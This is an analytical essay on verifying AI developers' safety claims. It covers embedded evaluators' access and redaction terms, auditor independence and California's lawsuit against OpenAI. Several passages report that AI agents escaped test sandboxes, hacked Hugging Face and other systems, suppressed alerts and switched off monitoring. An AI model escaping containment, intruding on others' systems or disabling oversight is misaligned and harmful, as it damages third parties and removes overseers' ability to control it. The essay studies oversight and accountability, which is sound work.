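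OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, under human direction. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a human to intervene, which makes the announcement easier to interpret and less impressive. This detail is probably more reliable than OpenAI's headline claim because it works against it.

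In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. It acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

It is hard to tell whether a developer would want to overstate or understate such a number. A high figure makes the company look more advanced than its rivals, which appeals to investors. It could also alarm regulators, or support the company's case if it wants the whole industry to slow down. These figures therefore do not count as admissions against interest.

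Anthropic's figure also depends on what "leads" means. If an engineer chooses the problem, Claude designs and runs the experiments, and the engineer rejects two of the results, reasonable people could disagree about who led the work. Small changes in the definition could reclassify many projects.

A model may rate a similar model's work too highly. Suppose that Claude led 10 out of 100 projects, and that the rater identified all 10 but wrongly credited Claude with leading 16 of the other 90. Anthropic would then report 26%. But a rater with the same bias in February would have reported about 18% even if Claude had led nothing, and Anthropic reported less than 1%. A constant bias therefore can't explain the rise. The figure would be more doubtful if Anthropic had switched to a more lenient rating model in between, or if Claude had begun to write up its work in a way that made its part look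 larger.

An outside evaluator could settle much of this in a few weeks by drawing 200 projects at random from both months, hiding the model's ratings, and asking the staff on each project who had chosen the question, designed the work and decided what to do next. If the staff's answers matched the model's ratings on nearly all the projects, the 26% figure would deserve a good deal of trust. But the evaluator would need Anthropic's permission to see unpublished research and interview the people doing it.

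## Can an evaluator be independent of the firm that admits it?

An evaluator who needs a firm's permission to inspect it has a reason to stay on good terms with the firm. In many industries the firm also chooses and pays the evaluator, which strengthens that reason. The best evidence on how much this distorts findings comes from factories in India.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Under the old system, each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee, which was often too low to pay for proper measurements. An auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client.

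Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They studied 473 plants over two years and picked about half of them at random to follow new rules:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid auditors a flat fee that covered the cost of doing the work properly;
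- technicians went back to some of the plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, which the researchers called back-checking;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings agreed with the back-checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. For every 100 plants, auditors cleared 93, and at least 52 of those were over the limit. A plant picked at random had a 41% chance of being within the limit, and a clean report raised that to 44% at most, so the regulator learned almost nothing from the audits.

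Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the pollution limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so they evidently already knew how to measure pollution. Their honesty depended on the terms of the job, which is a good reason to study an evaluator's contract as well as its character.

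Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from a regulator that could shut them down. Truthful audits changed the plants' conduct in this case partly because a regulator with legal power was reading them.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Central payment might have achieved little without the back-checks, for example. This matters for AI because a technician can measure the dust in a chimney twice and compare the results, but nobody has an equally reliable instrument for measuring whether a model is deceptive.

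### Who pays, and who comes back

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses a change in how a rating agency was paid to help isolate the effect of who pays. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged bond issuers, while Standard & Poor's charged the investors who used its ratings. Standard & Poor's switched to charging issuers in 1974.

Before Standard & Poor's began charging issuers for ratings, it gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. Afterwards its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The rise was limited to bonds that were likely to bring in large fees or had weaker credit, where the agency had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change. This evidence doesn't establish which ratings were more accurate, but it suggests that payment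 by issuers affected them.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before. The auditors were not assigned at random, so factories that paid for their own audits may have been better run. But the finding about return visits is worrying for embedded evaluation, because embedded evaluators work with the same firm repeatedly.

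### Six days, then three weeks

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI at first gave investigators from METR and Redwood Research only two days on its premises, according to Mother Jones. It later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. CNBC reported that METR took no payment for the work. But the investigators needed a new invitation for each visit, so OpenAI could have ended the on-site work after any of them without breaking a promise.

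A separate pilot review ran from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. According to Reuters, OpenAI escorted the researchers on site and made them use devices that never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its own agents. OpenAI told them it had since fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

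OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on October 22, about ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had done so.

Barring evaluators from mentioning gaps is more damaging than redaction. Readers can treat a report's conclusions with more caution when they can see a gap, but if evaluators can't mention gaps, every report looks complete and readers have to discount all of them a little. Dye described the same problem for silent firms. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in later work.

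### What Anthropic promised and delivered

On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. There were no established terms for doing this, so what the pledges meant depended on negotiations. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Later that week, Anthropic announced fairly generous terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cited a person familiar with the talks who said the company had recently become more open.

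Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

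METR is the only evaluator with these rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in that tier, but Anthropic said it would consider moving SecureBio up after its current review. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Readers who hear that "independent evaluators" have examined Anthropic therefore need to know which tier those evaluators were in.

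Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence mainly in terms of money. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic pays Accenture, the parent company of one of its evaluators, for the evaluations, though it has said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. One contract can hardly make a company as large as Accenture dependent on Anthropic, but auditors in Gujarat also had many clients and still tried to please each one.

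### A critical report with most of the evidence missing

METR published two reports about Anthropic on November 5. They came from an earlier agreement, not the embedded work, but they give some idea of how METR behaves when it disagrees with a developer.

METR spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team reviewed internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. One method, which includes other developers' models, gives 1.4.

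In informal polls, Anthropic employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also explains that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in one of Anthropic's system cards because METR had included newer, unreleased models.

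Even so, the finding that research has sped up is only modest evidence of METR's independence. It was embarrassing for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down, but investors might like it, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is stronger evidence. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A developer has little to gain when an evaluator publicly questions whether it has missed its own warning sign.

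Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

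Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In comments in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the exact causes of the speedup would have shown rivals how to go faster and so increased the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument for hiding methods, but it also serves Anthropic's interests, because the same redactions protect trade secrets. Outsiders can't tell how many redactions each purpose required.

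METR has now worked with the two developers on very different terms:

| METR's work in 2026 | Time and access | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, at OpenAI | Six days on site over three visits | METR's findings and some of the gaps in its access |
| Pilot review with Redwood, at OpenAI | Three weeks, one researcher from each | A broad summary, with no independent right to disclose redactions |
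| Study of research speed, at Anthropic | 11 weeks, internal data and about 15 interviews | The main conclusions, less than half of the most useful evidence, and where the gaps are |
| Embedded evaluation, at Anthropic | Six staff with access similar to employees' | Findings that Anthropic can't veto, with narrower redactions that METR can dispute |

A reader who trusts METR should still give these four pieces of work different weight. The embedded evaluation has the best terms, and METR's first reports from it will show whether the "narrowly defined" redactions are narrow in practice. If Anthropic again removes most of the useful evidence, the new wording will have made little difference.

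### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October, before OpenAI had finished negotiating with its own evaluators, it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was about to sign contracts with several.

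Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who gives an evaluator a confidential document may be both breaking a company rule and helping the evaluator do a better job. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three employees shared and what OpenAI had allowed them to share.

The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If he is right about their fear, an engineer who notices a problem now has a strong reason not to mention it to an evaluator, even if OpenAI would have welcomed the conversation. OpenAI could reduce this fear by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with evaluators and promising not to punish them for it.

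### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16. Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models, and Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies how models behave.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it can see | How much it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Tests four claims that it proposed itself |
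| Goodfire | Training runs, through the internal workings of models | What it calls "deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Saved versions of the model and records of its training, testing and monitoring | Sets its own priorities within that run |
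| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests and past records | Reviews OpenAI's tests and can run some of its own |

This is much more than most outsiders have ever seen, but less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that OpenAI tied the program to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans a more complete assessment with Transluce in early 2027, so it may still keep that pledge.

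Some of the agreements' strictest terms limit conversations with staff. Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, but if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the staff messaging system.

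A list of approved employees would probably have left out the team that noticed agents reaching the internet in May 2026, because neither an evaluator nor OpenAI's leaders would have known that the team had anything important to report. An evaluator might find such people by reading internal messages or letting any employee drop in for a private talk.

The people Transluce sends also need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company should check outsiders before giving them access to its most sensitive systems, but "confidentiality" is loose enough that OpenAI could use it to exclude a persistent critic. Transluce could make such misuse harder by reporting how many people OpenAI turned down and on which of the three grounds.

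Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI provides computing power, devices and a place to work. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR doesn't accept compensation for its evaluations either, though developers give it access to their models and free use of them. Goodfire's role is less like an auditor's, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. If the report is accurate, the refusal is a good sign of independence, but an evaluator that a developer might buy has an unusual reason to please that developer.

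When Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce goes first to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. It can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive Transluce's findings without redactions. This protects against a manager who wants to hide unfavorable findings, but it is much less useful if the board shares the manager's view, because none of these steps leads outside OpenAI.

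### Whether OpenAI can veto a finding

Mother Jones objected that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what evaluators examine. The terms that Apollo and Transluce have published don't support the stronger charge that OpenAI can veto findings it dislikes.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affected its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to two restrictions, and can say publicly if those restrictions made a meaningful difference. Both evaluators are therefore better placed than METR and Redwood were in the summer.

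A company can keep a finding from the public without vetoing it. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, like the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce discovered that such a model was dangerous, it could tell the board's committee but not the public. This is the most serious weakness in its agreement, since the public otherwise learns about such models only if OpenAI discloses them or something goes wrong.

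Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that someone had switched off a monitor for a week in October, Apollo couldn't report it without OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence.

1. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this. If it does, Apollo can publish.
2. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for records that show the gap. If it finds them, it can publish.
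3. If it has no access to such records, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be mistaken and a rumor in an official-looking report could do unfair damage. But it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report when the only evidence is a person's word. If Apollo reports that OpenAI declined to confirm something, that deserves close attention, particularly if it happens more than once.

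A firm can most easily prevent an unwelcome finding by refusing the access needed to make it. Transluce can request more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then take refusals into account, but they will not learn about access that Transluce did not know enough to request.

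### Security, trade secrets and the missing standard

Developers have a legitimate reason to be careful about admitting evaluators. Reuters reported that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. Evaluators can also be easier to attack than developers, since an evaluator with fewer than 50 full-time staff will find it hard to match the security of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

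These concerns justify some of the terms better than others. Keeping devices on the premises makes theft harder without hiding any findings. Removing a detail about how OpenAI trains its models protects a trade secret, and the evaluator can still publish its conclusion. Neither concern justifies barring an evaluator from saying that something was redacted. Security is also a weak reason to limit conversations between employees and evaluators whom OpenAI has already screened and allowed to work in its building, although the company may reasonably want a record of what they discuss.

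OpenAI also told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation. It said it expects its relationships with evaluators to deepen, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Practice was certainly unsettled, but by November OpenAI had two recent examples it could have copied. Anthropic had published terms that gave much broader access, and METR had proposed in October that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI could fairly reply that Anthropic's arrangement was only a month old and that nobody knew whether it would lead to leaks.

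The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a general standard for outside assessments called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for access, independence and transparency. These minimums help in negotiations because an evaluator who refuses a bad term can point to a rule that its peers also follow. Without such a rule, a developer can tell each evaluator that the others have accepted less.

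Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot, which will let readers compare the pilot with others. But an evaluator can document its conditions without meeting the minimum. For example, it could report accurately under AEF-1 that it had poor access and no right to publish half its findings. The standard would be more powerful if evaluators refused to call work independent when it fell below the minimum, or if a law required developers to offer at least the minimum terms.

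### When access works like a fee

METR and Transluce avoid the conflict of interest that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat, since neither depends on payment from OpenAI. METR can afford this because donors committed about $71 million to it in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. But an evaluator also needs access to the firm, which donors can't provide.

For an evaluator that wants to return, the cost of publishing a harsh finding is roughly

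fall in the chance of being readmitted × value of future access

Suppose an evaluator values another year of access to a developer at $5 million, counting the research, staff and donations it could bring. If a harsh report cuts the evaluator's chance of readmission from 90% to 60%, publishing it has an expected cost of 0.3 × $5 million, or $1.5 million. The evaluator would be as tempted to soften its report as an auditor who risked losing a fee of that size. The pressure is strong in AI because few developers train the most capable models, so an evaluator shut out by one has few alternatives.

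An evaluator may give in to the firm without noticing, by dropping a harsh sentence because the evidence is slightly weak or deciding that a redaction isn't worth an argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about such decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, in some cases held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though it stood by its conclusions. A careful scientist might make each of these decisions even with no access at stake. But if METR required stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, its reports would be biased towards the developer even if every sentence was true.

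An evaluator also has a reputation to protect, which gives it a reason not to go easy on the firm. METR's donors and readers value it because they think it is honest, and it would lose much of their support if a developer it had cleared turned out to be hiding something obvious. As with firms, this works only if somebody is likely to find out, and readers will seldom learn that an evaluator softened a paragraph, though they might eventually learn that it missed a disaster.

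Developers can also bias results through their choice of evaluator, even if no evaluator softens its findings. Suppose that half of the qualified evaluators catch 80% of false claims and the other half catch 20%. Evaluators assigned at random would catch 50% on average, and a clean report would raise a reader's belief in a claim from 70% to 82%. If the developer always picked a lenient evaluator, a clean report should raise that belief only to about 74%. OpenAI doesn't seem to have done this, since METR and Apollo are among the evaluators most willing to criticize developers. The risk is greater when the agreements come up for renewal, because OpenAI then knows which evaluators caused it the most trouble.

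### What would show independence in practice

The most convincing sign of an evaluator's independence would be a harsh report followed by more access. Transluce's pilot offers an early chance to look for this, because OpenAI has said it intends to invite Transluce back in 2027. If Transluce reports serious faults in OpenAI's tests and then returns with broader access, other evaluators will have less reason to fear that criticizing a firm will end their access. They will have more reason to fear it if OpenAI withdraws the invitation after a harsh report. If Transluce publishes mild findings and returns, outsiders will learn little, because OpenAI's tests may simply have been good.

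Refusals will also be informative if readers look at what OpenAI refused rather than how often. An evaluator that has 38 of its 40 requests granted has still done badly if the other two concerned the agents most likely to escape. The evaluator should report how long it waited as well, since a request granted in the last week of a six-week pilot is nearly useless.

Back-checks like those in Gujarat could be used on embedded evaluators. After an evaluator had finished, a second team that the developer had not chosen could repeat a random tenth of the work, including some interviews, with the same access. The second team would only have to check whether the first had described the records correctly, followed up what employees told it, and reported the bad news it found. This wouldn't require a perfect test for deceptive models. An evaluator who expected a back-check would be less likely to leave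 things out.

Redactions need a similar check. A retired judge or a government official with the right clearance could read the full report and decide whether each redaction protected a real secret. Public disputes between METR and Anthropic are a reasonable substitute for now, but METR has to argue without revealing the evidence, so readers will often have to guess who is right.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. Bank inspectors also work beside the people they examine and keep a great deal secret. But the law requires their presence, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't remove them. Anthropic and OpenAI admit evaluators voluntarily and can decide not to readmit them after a bad report. An evaluator's position will be much stronger when developers no longer have that choice.

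## What happens when a safety claim proves false

A developer can refuse to readmit an evaluator, but it can't opt out of the laws against deceiving the public. American states forbid businesses to mislead people, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar ban nationally. These laws cover blog posts and system cards as well as advertisements. In 2016 the FTC brought a case against Volkswagen for advertising its rigged diesel cars as clean. In November 2026 California brought a comparable case against OpenAI, partly over what the company had told people about how safely it tested its models.

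### How a blog post becomes evidence

To win an ordinary fraud case, a victim has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, that the victim relied on it, and that this caused a loss. California's attorney general has to prove much less under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which counts a business practice as "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The state doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any customer lost money.

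Suppose a system card claims that staff watch every dangerous test around the clock, but the duty roster shows that nobody worked weekends. In a fraud case, the victim's lawyers would have to find out whether the card's author knew that nobody worked weekends. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state could compare the card with the roster and argue that the card misled readers.

A law that ignores intent also applies to a firm that believed its own false claim, as OpenAI would have if it had denied on July 17 that it attacked Hugging Face. Such a law therefore gives companies a reason to check their claims before publishing them.

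Public statements are also the easiest part of a case for an outsider to prove. In a separate lawsuit over ChatGPT in June 2026, the Florida Attorney General made the allegations about OpenAI's public statements from personal knowledge and all the others only "upon information and belief".

A company can escape liability by keeping its safety claims vague. American courts generally treat such claims as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable person relies on. A company can therefore publish "We take safety seriously" with fairly little legal risk, but "Our test agents cannot reach the internet" is riskier because a judge can compare it with the facts.

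### What California says OpenAI got wrong

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it oversees, on November 16. The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* paraphrases four assurances that the state considers misleading:

| What OpenAI told the public, according to California | What California says happened |
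|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources |
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later |
| Its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models from breaking out | It tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could exploit |
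| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It left out or removed safeguards during experiments, broke its own internal policies, and continued despite evidence that its defenses were too weak |

OpenAI will struggle to deny that there were warning signs, because it described several in its August report. The second row is more open to dispute. OpenAI says its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on July 20, before the two companies matched their evidence.

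The state also alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed its models without adequate safeguards. This is harder to prove, because the early signs may have been seen only by employees who didn't understand them and not by the executives who would have. The deception claim can succeed without this allegation.

Much depends on what readers took the assurances to mean. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, notes that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. If software monitored every test continuously, OpenAI could argue that its oversight was constant, even if readers had pictured a person watching. That argument would be weaker if the software didn't work. According to the Associated Press, Bonta points out that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company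 had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and notes that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying in August that it felt "very weird and unprecedented". Both descriptions could be fair, because OpenAI could have expected that an agent trained to hack might try to leave its sandbox without expecting hundreds of agents to cooperate against another company. California only needs the escape attempt to have been foreseeable to argue that OpenAI should have built a stronger sandbox.

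### Eighty losses of control

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta then described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Opening a forbidden web page and stealing a stranger's passwords could each count as one loss of control. Because the admission was against OpenAI's interest, it is good evidence that the attack was not a unique failure, but very little evidence of how dangerous the other cases were.

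Some of the incidents were serious. California lists intrusions into code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases with sensitive health information. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). In response, the state cites the June intrusion into an Australian government portal for health statistics. The two sides could settle this disagreement quickly if OpenAI listed every incident, including what each agent reached and what it did there.

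California accuses OpenAI of refusing to produce such a list. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. Pusateri denied that the company had stonewalled and said OpenAI had briefed Bonta's office several times. Both could be right, since a company can give many briefings without providing a complete list.

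Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI keep its records of the attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model involved as one OpenAI had "released" in July, although OpenAI says it never meant to release the prototype that did most of the damage. Even officials investigating a company may misunderstand basic facts about it.

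Pusateri also objected that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That doesn't answer the charge of misleading the public, because a company can misdescribe a problem that its rivals share. But the objection does raise a fair question about the number 80, since a developer that had never counted its losses of control would have had no such number to give Bonta and might look safer as a result.

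### Customers and strangers

California makes two claims in the lawsuit. The first, unfair competition, covers the misleading statements and the unauthorized access to other people's systems. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. A factory that pollutes a town's air is a traditional example. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

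The nuisance claim doesn't require a false statement, so it is useful to people who never bought anything from OpenAI. Polluters and British banks lost little reputation when they harmed people who weren't their customers, so the law may have to provide most of the deterrence in such cases. OpenAI could argue that it didn't deceive its customers about anything that mattered to them, because they didn't choose ChatGPT for the way its research sandbox worked. But the danger to Hugging Face didn't depend on what those customers believed.

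Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2019 three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a long nuisance case over lead paint in California homes. The courts in that case had relied partly on how the companies promoted the paint. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, because it thought nuisance law shouldn't govern the sale of lawful products. California's own precedent is more helpful to Bonta, but no court has settled whether unsafe research on software can be a nuisance.

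The state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of any profits from the misconduct. It also asks for a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Each of two defendants would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, but $2.5 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million misled Californians.

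Courts have accepted very large counts of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. Those violations involved material that reached doctors and patients who might use the product. A technical post about sandboxes has a smaller audience, and fewer of its readers make decisions based on it.

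California is suing OpenAI, but it also has a financial interest in the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. This gives the state a reason to settle on lenient terms, though an elected attorney general may also gain from looking tough.

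All of this is still alleged, and no court has ruled on either claim. On November 22, Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, but this added no evidence.

### Other officials with the same tool

OpenAI already faced lawsuits over other safety claims. On October 14, eight state attorneys general each sued it, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). The alleged victims in those cases are users, so the claim is more directly connected to the harm than in California's case.

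PPC Land reported that Florida's lawsuit asks for up to $10,000 per violation and names Sam Altman personally. Altman would still owe a personal judgment if he changed jobs, whereas a manager can leave behind a judgment that only the company has to pay.

The FTC is investigating the whole industry. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on September 30, and Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order against further deception and can seek fines if the company breaks the order. A finding against one developer would therefore mainly affect what that developer said next, although the FTC can demand documents from all developers in the meantime.

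### Laws written for AI developers

Consumer law applies when a company publishes something misleading, but it rarely requires a company to publish anything. Newer laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The European Union's AI Act relies more on documents that developers give to the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models.

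| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| What the developer publishes or reports | A safety framework; a report with each new model; critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | A safety framework; safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | Technical documents, risk assessments and serious incidents, mostly to the AI Office |
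| Who checks | The attorney general can sue; no compulsory audit | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 makes a developer's promises enforceable. Fortune (2026) explains that a company must follow the framework it publishes and may not mislead the public about whether it is doing so. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines partly as a danger of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It excuses statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith, and in this respect is more forgiving than the Unfair Competition Law.

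The EU's AI Act focuses on what companies tell officials. A developer that gives the AI Office incorrect or misleading information risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks its other duties. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Signatories write a framework and a detailed report on each model for the AI Office, and publish summaries where necessary. The Code also expects them to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. A confidential report can be more candid than a public one because rivals and customers won't read it, but the public then has to trust that the AI Office reads it carefully.

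California's new laws on accrediting verifiers (SB 813) and registering auditors (AB 1405) don't fill the gap in the table, because hiring a verifier remains voluntary. The federal FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire one, but the bill was still in committee in September.

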